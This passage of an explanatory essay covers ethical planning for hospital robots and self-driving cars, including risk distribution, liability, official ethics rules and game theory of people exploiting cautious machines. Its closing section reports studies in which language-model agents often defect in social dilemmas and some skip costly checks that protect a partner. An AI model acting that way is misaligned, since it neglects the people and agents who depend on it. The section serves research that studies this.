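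Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide alone whose life takes priority, but a weaker reason to leave out a random choice, which favours neither robot and would probably have saved one of them in many of the 14 failed runs.

### Who sets the ranking?

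Tummala and Inclezan assume that experts in the relevant field and specialists in ethics will set the penalties together. In practice, the engineers who build a planner often make many of these decisions. Halder and colleagues, for example, chose the order of their twelve rules and the width of the grades, which they list in their source code. The grades determine when a lower-ranked rule can affect the choice.

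Evidence can settle some of the questions behind a ranking. A hospital can measure how often children run at robots and how much patients suffer from late medicine. How much delay for a patient is worth a given risk to a child is a moral question, so measurement can't settle it. But the hospital can check whether different answers would change the robot's choice. If everyone consulted sets the weight on delay between 0.3 and 0.9, they all agree on Slow even if they disagree about the exact number. If their answers range from 0.9 to 1.3, the disagreement changes what the robot does, and somebody has to resolve it.

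The form of the question also matters. In a small study by Svegliato and colleagues, experts produced better-behaved cars when they stated a moral constraint than when they adjusted numerical rewards. But Halder and colleagues cite user studies that question how well people can interpret formal rules written in signal temporal logic, so publishing such rules may do little to help patients or parents judge them.

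People can judge what a ranking leads to more easily than the ranking itself. Most would object to a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at 85 mph, but few would notice the flaw in the table of penalty points that produced this behavior. Tummala and Inclezan suggest that policymakers look for weaknesses in a policy by simulating agents with different attitudes to the rules. The same approach could test a robot's ranking before anyone installs it.

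Designers also need to decide who may change the ranking. The blood-delivery robot sounds its horn when somebody marks a delivery as urgent, and the car in the simulated town ignores speed limits when its controller declares an emergency. Staff on a busy ward have a reason to mark every delivery as urgent. If they can do so freely, the emergency ranking will become the normal one, whatever the ethics specialists agreed.

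## Who bears the risk that remains

Even when everyone agrees on how to rank harm and delay, a robot may have to choose whom to endanger. Moving slowly past the child in the corridor has an expected harm of 0.6, and she bears all of it. Suppose the robot could instead pass on the other side, close to a patient on crutches, with an expected harm of 0.6 to him and none to her. A planner that compares only total expected harm would rate the two plans equally, even though the choice matters to the child and the patient.

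### Four ways to share a risk

The *risk* to a person is the expected harm to that person alone. It is the sum of the probability of each possible kind of collision multiplied by its severity.

Now suppose the corridor is busier, and the robot has four routes past the child, the patient and a nurse. The numbers are again invented.

| Route | Child | Patient | Nurse | Total risk | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
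| A | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

A robot that minimises total risk takes route A, which puts four fifths of that risk on the child. A robot that aims for equal risk takes D. One that protects the worst-off person, by making the largest individual risk as small as possible, takes C. One that minimises total risk but caps each person's risk at 1 takes B, because the cap rules out A.

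Equality looks least attractive here, because D is worse than C for all three people. Philosophers call this the *levelling-down* objection. Protecting the worst-off can also go too far. Under that rule, a route with a risk of 0.69 for everyone would rank above C, even though it would lower the child's risk by only 0.01 while raising the patient's by 0.09 and the nurse's by 0.29. A cap avoids both problems, but somebody has to choose the number, and a cap of 1.2 would allow A again.

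### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine all four ideas in a planner for self-driving cars and add a fifth, responsibility. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each path poses to every road user, and chooses one.

The planner estimates the probability of a collision using a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The network gives a most likely path for each one, with a normal distribution around it to represent the uncertainty. The planner does not account for other sources of uncertainty, such as sensor errors.

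Severity is a number H between 0 and 1. It depends mainly on how abruptly a crash would change a person's speed. If road user B hits road user A, the change for A is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The planner converts this into harm by

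H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records and reflect the chance of serious injury. They depend on the area of impact and on whether a vehicle protects the person. The researchers deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

The risk to a person on a given path is the highest value of probability times harm at any moment. The researchers don't add up the risks from each moment, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. The drawback is that a car that stays dangerously close to a cyclist for ten seconds may score no worse than one that comes that close for only an instant.

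The planner then applies a cap, the *maximum acceptable risk*. It takes a path above the cap only if it has no better kind of path available, so the cap never leaves the car without a plan, as a fixed moral constraint can. Among acceptable paths, it minimises a sum of costs for risk, travel time and comfort. If no path is acceptable, it considers only risk. The cost for risk is

w_B · (average risk) + w_E · (average difference in risk between two people) + w_M · (greatest possible harm)^γ − w_B · Σ rᵢRᵢ

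The greatest possible harm counts no matter how unlikely it is, but the exponent γ, which is at least 1, reduces its influence. In the last term, Rᵢ is the risk to person i, and rᵢ, which ranges from 0 to just under 1, is that person's responsibility for the danger. The planner therefore gives less weight to the safety of people who cause the danger.

The equality term can make the planner reject a path that is better for one person and worse for nobody. Suppose three people each face a risk of 0.8, and another path would halve one person's risk without changing the other two people's risks, the greatest possible harm or the journey. The average risk falls from 0.8 to 0.67, but the average difference between two people's risks rises from 0 to 0.27. With equal weights, the cost rises from 0.8 to 0.93, so the planner rejects the new path. Keeping the weight on equality, w_E, below half of the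 weight on average risk, w_B, would prevent this.

The responsibility term in the 2022 version also has a flaw. The formula divides total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the deduction. With three road users, a person with a responsibility of 0.5 gets a weight of 1/3 − 1/2, which is negative, so this part of the formula rewards endangering them. The researchers meant to rule this out, and dividing the deduction by the number of road users would do so.

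The researchers tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a standard planner that ignored risk and a selfish planner that minimised only the risk to its own car, using the 100 highest risk values for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for everyone compared with the standard planner. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others was clearly lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Their risk fell by more than the car's rose, although it remained higher than the car's because a crash hurts them more.

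Harm in the simulated accidents followed a similar pattern, except that total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. There were too few accidents to conclude much from this. The experiment also can't show whether the equality and worst-off terms were useful, because the selfish planner gave other people no weight. Minimizing the sum of everyone's risk might have achieved most of the improvement. The researchers did not test the responsibility term, because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

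The researchers' university in Munich announced in a press release that it planned to road-test the software in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

### Counting the risk as others see it

Legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and philosopher Norbert Paulo published an early critique, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that its principles can conflict. The four routes in the corridor show that such conflicts occur. Weights can resolve them, but choosing the weights then settles most of the moral questions, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave that choice to future studies and public agreement.

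Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the earlier planner estimates risk only from its own car's point of view. They argue that the same encounter can carry different risks for the people in it, because a crash may injure one more than another and because one may know less about what the other will do, and that the planner accounts for neither difference. This seems unfair about injury, since the planner's harm formula treats a pedestrian and a car very differently. But the planner does leave out what other people know. A driver with a car in her blind spot may be dangerously surprised by its manoeuvre, even if that car has calculated it perfectly.

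The researchers' own planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's next move and includes that uncertainty in the person's risk. It can minimise the risk to the car (*egoistic*), the risk to the others (*altruistic*) or the average of the two (*collective*). They compared these three options in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway, with three levels of uncertainty.

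Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. It never raised total risk, and the car lost little progress, travelling an average of about 52 metres in the junction scenarios under both settings. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did.

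The car's behaviour also depended on how well other drivers could predict it. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they were fairly sure what it would do, and waited for a larger gap when they were not.

Tolksdorf and colleagues set the levels of uncertainty by hand because methods for estimating them are still at an early stage. The other vehicles didn't react to the car, so the simulation could not show whether a less surprising car causes fewer crashes. The percentages measure the risk scores that the planner was minimising, not injuries. The collective setting minimises total risk, with a fuller account of who faces it, and contains no special principle of fairness.

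*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) also applies the idea to reinforcement learning. It trains an "ethical" driver to reduce both average risk and large differences in risk, treating all road users equally, and compares it with a "selfish" driver.

### Why these are not trolley cases

Much of the debate about self-driving cars has concerned trolley cases, such as whether to hit one pedestrian or five. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), by Noah Goodall, lists the usual complaints that these cases offer a false choice between two extremes, fix the outcomes in advance, assume perfect knowledge and seem unrealistic. They also exclude any balancing of risks, because somebody certainly dies under either option.

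A real car distributes risk all the time, mostly in small amounts. Suppose a fleet overtakes cyclists ten million times a year. Leaving a wider gap reduces the cyclist's risk of serious injury from two in a million to one in a million each time, but adds 0.3 in a million to the risk that someone in an oncoming car is seriously injured. Over a year, the wider gap means about ten fewer injured cyclists and three more injured people in cars. The setting therefore affects who gets hurt, even if no car is ever in a situation where it must hit one person or another.

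The programmers also make this choice in advance, for people they cannot identify, whereas a bystander at a railway switch can see exactly who will die. A policy chosen in advance is easier to justify to everyone it affects, since most of them don't know whether they will gain or lose from it.

Probabilities do not remove the moral problem, however. If a car can either keep going, with a 0.9 chance of killing each of three people, or swerve, with a 0.9 chance of killing someone else, the choice is very close to a trolley case. An expert group advising the European Commission treats such dilemmas as a limit case of risk management in its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The group points out that it may be hard to say exactly when ordinary driving turns into a dilemma.

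Uncertainty also gives engineers a reason to prefer simple responses. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) argues that a car in a crash scenario should brake by default rather than swerve. Braking usually reduces the severity of a collision without steering the car toward someone else. The default still needs exceptions, such as when the lane beside the car is clearly empty.

### Should people who create a risk bear more of it?

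In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen imagines three students racing home from a party. They jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can't stop in time and can avoid them only by swerving towards a man on the footpath. Swerving would endanger one person instead of three, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong, because the students recklessly created the danger and the man had no part in it.

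Kauppinen then changes the story so that the three are marathon runners who believe the road is closed, and a misleading sign has sent them the wrong way. They cause the danger just as the students did, but they couldn't have known about it. He thinks the driver may now swerve towards the one person, since nobody has a weaker claim to safety than anyone else.

On his account, a person is *liable* to bear a risk if she had a reasonable alternative but voluntarily did something she could have known might create it. Liability means that directing the risk towards her does not wrong her, not that she deserves to be hurt. The argument rests on the idea that people should bear the results of gambles they choose to take, but not of sheer bad luck.

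The principle is appealing when the risks are otherwise equal. It is harder to accept that three people should face probable death for a moment of foolishness so that one person avoids the same risk. Kauppinen allows for degrees of liability, which a planner could reflect by giving a reckless person's risk somewhat less weight. But the size of this discount would matter a great deal, and he gives no way to calculate it.

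A car must also recognise who is reckless. Geisslinger and colleagues propose working out where each road user could legally go and holding anyone outside that area responsible for a collision there. This test is practical, but it would hold the lost runners responsible, and perhaps a small child who chases a ball into the road. The researchers acknowledge that someone may be running for their life. A car may be unable to tell why a person ran, however good its cameras are. In the corridor, the child is too young to foresee the danger, so her running gives the robot no reason to discount her safety.

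The researchers also defend the responsibility term as a deterrent, since pedestrians might otherwise step in front of self-driving cars, knowing the cars will stop. But a fine could deter pedestrians too, without making the car less careful about hitting them.

### Passengers and bystanders

Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to passengers. Suppose a well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control and can only either hit a sunbather in a park or fall into a ravine with its user. The user chose an activity that she knew might endanger others, while the sunbather did not. Kauppinen concludes that the car should place more of the risk on the user. He suggests that, because she took every precaution, the car might choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking her life and a 1/5 chance of risking the sunbather's.

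Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that the user did only what other users do and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this is a good reason not to blame her, but that somebody has to bear the risk, and her choice helped to create it. A human driver might be entitled to save her own life in such a case, but a programmer has no life at stake and, in Kauppinen's view, must act as a neutral third party.

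The argument depends on the user having a real choice. It hardly applies to a child in the back seat, or to someone who needs the car to get to hospital. Similarly, the patient waiting for medicine benefits from the robot's journey but can't reasonably do without it. So benefiting from a risk isn't enough to make someone liable to bear it. Still, the patient's benefit doesn't give the child a reason to accept the danger.

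Everyone might have a reason to accept a policy that makes everyone safer. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) compares such a policy to vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but if it lowers everyone's risk and nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed, getting vaccinated was in those people's interest too. The commission therefore thinks that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduces the risk to every road user equally.

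This condition is hard to meet. A policy that cut the yearly risk of death from 5 to 2 in 100,000 for people in cars but raised it from 5 to 6 for pedestrians might save many lives, yet pedestrians would have no such reason to agree to it. Hölzer likewise warns that a fall in the number of accidents can hide a shift of risk from passengers to more vulnerable people.

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to permit such shifts, because passengers buy or hire the cars. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) expresses doubt that firms will comply with ethical limits that reduce their profits, since firms generally aim to give customers what they want. Distributing risk fairly may therefore require regulation as well as better planners.

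### Is extra protection for vulnerable people discrimination?

Experts surveyed in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) repeatedly said that self-driving cars should take special care around pedestrians and cyclists, for example by driving more slowly in pedestrian zones. An obvious objection is that a car that takes more care around cyclists than around other drivers seems to treat cyclists' lives as worth more.

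Bonnefon and colleagues reply that the aim is equal protection. They recommend comparing each group's share of harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5% of the time and 15% of the deaths, they would suffer three times their share. A car could then slow down near them and give them more space, even if this left less space for others. Bonnefon and colleagues would allow this only if the car can detect cyclists reliably and the change does not raise the total harm to any other group above its current level.

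Much of this extra care needs no special weighting. A planner that measures risk as probability times severity already keeps further away from a cyclist than from a car, because a collision would injure the cyclist more. An additional weight for vulnerability needs a separate argument, such as that road traffic has long been unfair to cyclists. Severity estimates can also lead to unfairness. If a car could detect that one cyclist wore a helmet and another did not, minimising total risk would steer it closer to the helmeted cyclist, who had taken more care.

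Age and disability are more delicate. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that cars might be more cautious near young children, wheelchair users and people with impaired sight. The German commission, however, strictly prohibits distinctions based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. The two positions are compatible if extra caution belongs to ordinary driving and the ban applies only once a crash is inevitable. But a planner that continuously distributes risk has no clear point at which to switch. One solution would be to let age and disability affect the car's predictions and speed, but never the value it places on a person's injury. Children, for example, move less predictably, so the car could slow down near them.

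### Official rules for unavoidable accidents

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving puts human life above animals and property. It concedes that this rule can end up harming people, for instance if a damaged tanker spills oil, but keeps it because it is workable and prevents the most harm in most cases. It also holds that no programme can resolve a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.

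The commission allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but says it is "prohibited to offset victims against one another," so a car may not sacrifice one person to save several others. People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved, although the commission also refuses to require passengers to give up their lives for others. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

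This conflicts with Kauppinen's view that the driver in the lost runners case may endanger one innocent person to spare three. Whether planners that minimise total risk meet the commission's condition depends partly on what they are compared with. They make passengers slightly less safe than a selfish planner would, so they don't reduce everyone's risk equally, but they might make everybody safer than human drivers do.

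The European expert group places less emphasis on the final moment. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that it may be impermissible to let a car actively choose to collide with a particular person, and they do not try to specify the right outcome for every dilemma. They consider a car's behaviour acceptable by default if the car followed their principles, including fair distribution of risk, throughout the events leading up to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. A car that caused the dilemma by approaching a crossing too fast would not meet this standard.

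They also set a minimum standard. No new model or software update may increase physical harm compared with conventional driving, or put any category of road user at greater risk. Less congestion or pollution cannot make up for more injuries. This works like a cap on risk, except that it applies to groups and is set at the level of risk in present-day traffic. In the busy corridor, the hospital could apply a similar standard by comparing the robot with a porter pushing a trolley. If the porter's usual route exposed children to a risk of 1, the robot could not take route A, even though that route has the lowest total risk.

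## When other agents respond to the planner's ethics

Comparing a robot with a porter assumes that people behave the same way around both. They may not, because a robot follows the same plan every day and people can learn what it will do. The corridor table makes a similar assumption, since its probabilities are the same for every plan.

### How yielding teaches people to push in

A planner that minimises expected violation estimates how often others will act in each way from how they acted before. But those people were responding to an earlier plan. If they change their behaviour once they know the new one, the planner should minimise

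E*(π) = Σ Pr(h | π, q_π) · C(h), summing over all histories h

where q_π describes how others behave after they have learned that the agent follows plan π. Data collected before the agent adopts π may say little about q_π.

*Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2018) describes an AI agent and a person meeting on a bridge too narrow for both. Each can wait or go. The table below uses the paper's payoffs for the person and adds invented violation costs for a robot carrying medicine.

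| | Visitor waits | Visitor goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | Violation 1, visitor −1 | Violation 3, visitor +1 |
| Robot goes | Violation 0, visitor −1 | Violation 10, visitor −2 |

Suppose visitors have so far gone one time in five. The expected violation is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 if the robot waits and 0.2 × 10 = 2 if it goes, so the robot always waits. A visitor who knows this does best to go. Once every visitor has learned this, the violation is 3 at each crossing, more than twice the original estimate. If the robot had always gone, visitors would have learned to wait, and its expected violation would have fallen from 2 to 0.

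Updating the estimates doesn't reveal the mistake, because waiting looks more sensible as more people exploit the robot. As the share of visitors who go rises from 0.2 to 1, the expected violation rises from 1.4 to 3 for waiting, but from 2 to 10 for going.

Wang and colleagues show that the AI agent should wait if it puts human welfare first or treats waiting as right in itself. Their calculation covers a single meeting, so it leaves out what the next visitor learns.

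There is some evidence that people exploit cautious machines. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, describe the "Freezing Robot Problem", in which pedestrians learn that a vehicle always stops for them, so it makes little or no progress. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) cites an earlier suggestion that pedestrians will gain "supremacy" over self-driving cars and that traffic may need new regulation. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which concluded that people act more selfishly towards computerised players and try to exploit them.

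This tendency is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States, who each played one round of a game for money. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. A hospital therefore can't assume estimates from one country will hold in another.

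### Retaliating, threatening and taking turns

One remedy is *reciprocity*, treating others as they have treated you. Researchers often study it in the *prisoner's dilemma*, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

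Repetition can change this. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and each player defects permanently once the other has defected. Cooperating throughout has an expected total payoff of 2/(1 − δ), while defecting now has one of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if δ is at least 0.5. Reciprocity may influence a nurse who meets the robot every day, but not a visitor who will never return.

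The planner doesn't have to be harsh. Wang and colleagues describe two algorithms for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that enforce a set relationship between the players' scores. The extortionate one limits its partner's gain over the mutual-defection score to a third of its own. When the two players score less than they would under full cooperation, the generous one accepts a loss three times its partner's. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with algorithms of both types in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*. The extortionate algorithms outscored all their opponents but earned less than the generous ones, because people refused to cooperate fully with them, even though refusing lowered their own scores.

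On the bridge, however, retaliation could mean driving at someone who pushed in yesterday. The robot would also have to recognise and remember people, which many patients and visitors might dislike. Instead of driving at someone, it could withhold a favour, such as carrying a nurse's parcels, if this doesn't harm a patient.

A robot could also commit to a known response. If visitors believe it will always go, they will wait. But when a visitor who doesn't know this steps onto the bridge, the robot must either endanger her or break the commitment.

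Committing to yield avoids that danger but encourages people to push in. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language models playing Chicken, in which two players each decide whether to swerve. The game has the same structure as the bridge. Mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38% when prompts described binding agreements, and to 26% when they described an exchange of messages. The models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve.

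The robot could also choose at random, going with probability p. A visitor who goes can then expect (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p, while one who waits gets −1, so going is better for her unless p is at least two thirds. But people usually dread a collision much more than a payoff of −2 suggests. If a collision is worth −20 to the visitor, she can expect 1 − 21p from going, and p = 0.1 is enough to make her wait.

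Soni and Fox tested a similar idea with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who each made 20 crossings. In their model, the vehicle and the pedestrian repeatedly choose between moving fast and moving slowly. Each becomes more likely, but never certain, to yield as they approach. For safety, the vehicle travelled at no more than 0.2 metres per second, pedestrians had to take small steps, and a passenger could stop the vehicle at any time.

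The vehicle treated a collision as equivalent to 100 seconds of delay, but the pedestrians' choices best fitted a figure of 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the pedestrians were partly avoiding uncomfortable closeness. If so, a vehicle might deter people by threatening to enter their personal space, with much less risk of injury. The experiment did not include a vehicle that always yielded, so it doesn't show how much freezing the method prevents. There was a small example of exploitation when the passenger made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this protection.

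Finally, a rule could have the robot and visitors take turns going first. If visitors know that the robot brakes for anyone, they still have a reason to go out of turn, so the rule needs other enforcement, such as a barrier or a member of staff.

The next table compares the plans after visitors have adapted, assuming that they value a collision at −20 and that one visitor in 50 doesn't know the robot's habits and always goes. When taking turns, the robot brakes for anyone who goes out of turn.

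| Robot's plan | Average violation | Collisions per 1,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 3 | 0 |
| Always go | 0.2 | 20 |
| Go one time in ten, at random | 0.96 | 2 |
| Take turns, with outside enforcement | 1.53 | 0 |

Even if the planner correctly predicts how visitors adapt, minimising expected violation favours the robot that always goes. That robot hits newcomers and small children, not the people who would have exploited its caution. If a collision had a violation score of 200 instead of 10, the random plan would have the lowest average violation, at 1.34, but it would hit the same kinds of people. Taking turns protects these people, but it adds some delay and enforcement expense and slightly reduces visitors' freedom.

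### Does someone else's wrongdoing loosen one's own norms?

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) asks whether you are justified in breaking a contract after a business partner has broken it and harmed you. One argument that you are is that a contract is an exchange, so a partner who keeps it alone gives something for nothing. The partner who broke it also has little standing to object if you do the same. And if breaches have no consequences, people may commit more of them, which would harm everyone who keeps the rules.

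One argument against abandoning a norm because another agent has broken it is that many norms protect someone other than the wrongdoer. If a rival company pollutes a river, the people downstream still have a claim to clean water, and a second polluter makes things worse for them. Other norms protect even the wrongdoer. A visitor who cut in front of a robot yesterday has not agreed to let it run him over today.

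Retaliation can also turn one mistake into a long series of defections. Suppose two players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma each copy the other's last move, and one defects by accident. They then take turns defecting until another accident occurs, and each averages 1.5 points per round instead of 2. Each sees its own defections as responses to the other's. Occasional forgiveness ends the cycle, but it also lets a deliberate cheat gain something.

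It seems best to ask to whom the agent owes each duty. When someone breaks a bargain with the agent, the breach can release the agent from its side of that bargain, but not from its duties to others or from the basic duty not to injure. The robot may stop giving way as a courtesy to someone who always jumps the queue, but it may not drive at him. The case is harder because the robot's restraint towards him delays treatment for the patient waiting for medicine. If staff can deal with him, the robot has no need to endanger him. If nobody can, protecting him still means that the patient waits longer.

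### Social laws

A *social law* restricts what each agent may do so that the agents don't obstruct one another. Shoham and Tennenholtz introduced the idea to AI research in 1992, for settings where the outcomes of actions are certain. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends it to settings where outcomes depend partly on chance.

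They first give each agent a default behaviour, usually doing nothing. The *single-agent projection* for agent i is the Markov decision process that i would face if all the others followed their defaults. Let Eᵢ be the expected reward of i's best plan in this projection. The real environment is *α-robust* for agent i if i receives at least α · Eᵢ when every agent follows a plan that is best in its own projection. It is α-robust overall if this holds for every agent. The value of α is above 0 and at most 1, and α = 1 means that every agent receives at least the reward it expected when it planned as if the others would follow their defaults.

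Planning is much easier for an agent that plans alone. With five agents and four actions each, it considers only its own four actions at each step instead of all 1,024 combinations.

An agent may have several equally good solo plans, and some may get in other agents' way. To find the highest possible α, the method lists every action that is optimal in each agent's projection. It then finds the combination of such actions that is worst for agent i. If this leaves i with an expected reward of Fᵢ, the highest level of robustness is

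α* = min over i of Fᵢ / Eᵢ

In the simplest example, two agents have to swap opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, and a collision leaves both with nothing. Without a law, neither can guarantee any reward. If a law allows only clockwise moves, both arrive safely.

A stricter law is not always better. Suppose a low speed limit gives E = 6 and α = 1, while a higher limit gives E = 10 and α = 0.7. An agent can count on 6 × 1 = 6 under the low limit and 10 × 0.7 = 7 under the higher one, even though the low limit is more robust.

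Fernandez and colleagues tested this trade-off on longer grids two squares wide. When every move succeeded, agents in separate lanes had α = 1. Agents swapping corners had low α because each had many equally good routes, some of which crossed. A law that made them move clockwise and change lanes as late as possible raised their α to 1. When moves could fail, no scenario was perfectly robust.

They then let agents choose between fast moves, which could slip, and slow moves, which never slipped but had a higher cost. When fast moves failed 20% or 40% of the time, a law requiring slow moves reduced the cost that agents in opposite lanes could guarantee, but made no difference for agents in parallel lanes. For agents swapping corners clockwise, the law reduced the guaranteed cost on short grids but increased it on long ones. The researchers suggest requiring agents to slow down only when another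 is near.

The guarantee assumes that every agent obeys the law and follows a plan that is best in its own projection. This is reasonable for a hospital's own robots, but not for a child playing in the corridor. Earlier work on *robust normative systems* addresses part of the problem by measuring how many agents can disobey before a system of norms stops working. A social law can supply conventions for passing, unlike the joint avoidance of harm through anticipated blame. Fernandez and colleagues let the legislator decide which law is fair, but even a law that always gave robots priority could be perfectly robust.

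### Language models in moral dilemmas

Language models increasingly act as agents, so researchers have started testing how they behave when a norm conflicts with a reward. Backmann and colleagues used a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a *public goods game*, in which players pay into a fund that grows and is then shared equally, even with those who paid nothing. They presented each game in neutral terms and in three moral settings, in which business partners had agreed to report their earnings truthfully, rival AI companies could violate users' privacy, or makers of a cleaning product could pollute to save money.

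The main experiments paired each model with an opponent that always cooperated or always defected. In some runs, the game ended early if the model earned too little. The researchers tested nine models, all since superseded. The table gives the average share of cooperative choices for five of them, counting partial contributions in the public goods game.

| Model | Neutral setting | Moral settings |
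|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 7.9% |

Moral language made every model more cooperative, but none cooperated consistently, and all cooperated less when they risked elimination. Most behaved best in the contract setting, where a breach harms only the partner, and worst in the privacy setting, where it harms outsiders. We would expect the opposite if the models were most careful with people who had no part in the dispute. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated partners better than rivals. A rival's pollution does little to justify one's own, but in the pollution setting Claude 3.7 Sonnet closely copied opponents that always defected.

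How newer models behave depends a lot on how researchers present the game. Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, and recent models nearly always defected in single-round dilemmas. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben and colleagues gave 15 models 1,535 realistic high-stakes scenarios, and the models achieved the best joint outcome in 61% of them. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time on average. This matters because planners often work from explicit payoffs.

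Agents cooperate more in repeated games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, with models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 over 20 rounds. The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. Someone who knew which model they were facing could exploit these differences.

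Tewolde and colleagues also compared ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. They measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation a mixed group of models achieved.

| Arrangement | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| Single round | 7% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners who can see past behaviour | 23–32% |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 70% |
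| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 80% |

In theory, each arrangement can sustain full cooperation, but universal defection is also stable under each. The low figure for reputation suggests that a hospital robot that mostly meets strangers would struggle to get cooperation, although people may respond to reputation better than these models do.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies a less visible way of letting others down. Moral hazard here means that an agent's effort lowers its own reward, mainly benefits others, and is hard to observe. Each of two agents must avoid a hidden unsafe option that only the other can discover. Checking for the other's unsafe option takes 0.10 from an agent's reward and means giving up a local reward of 0.35. If both check and use each other's warnings, each ends with 0.55, compared with 0.35 if neither checks.

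| Model | Chose to check | Both made the right final choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 77.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Fable 5 | 26.7% | 0% |

A second test fixed the partner's behaviour and varied how much of the team's reward went to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol always checked when its share was just large enough to make checking worthwhile for itself, and never when the share was just too small. Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking reduced its own reward, although it had seldom checked in the full game. A single test is therefore weak evidence of a general willingness to help.

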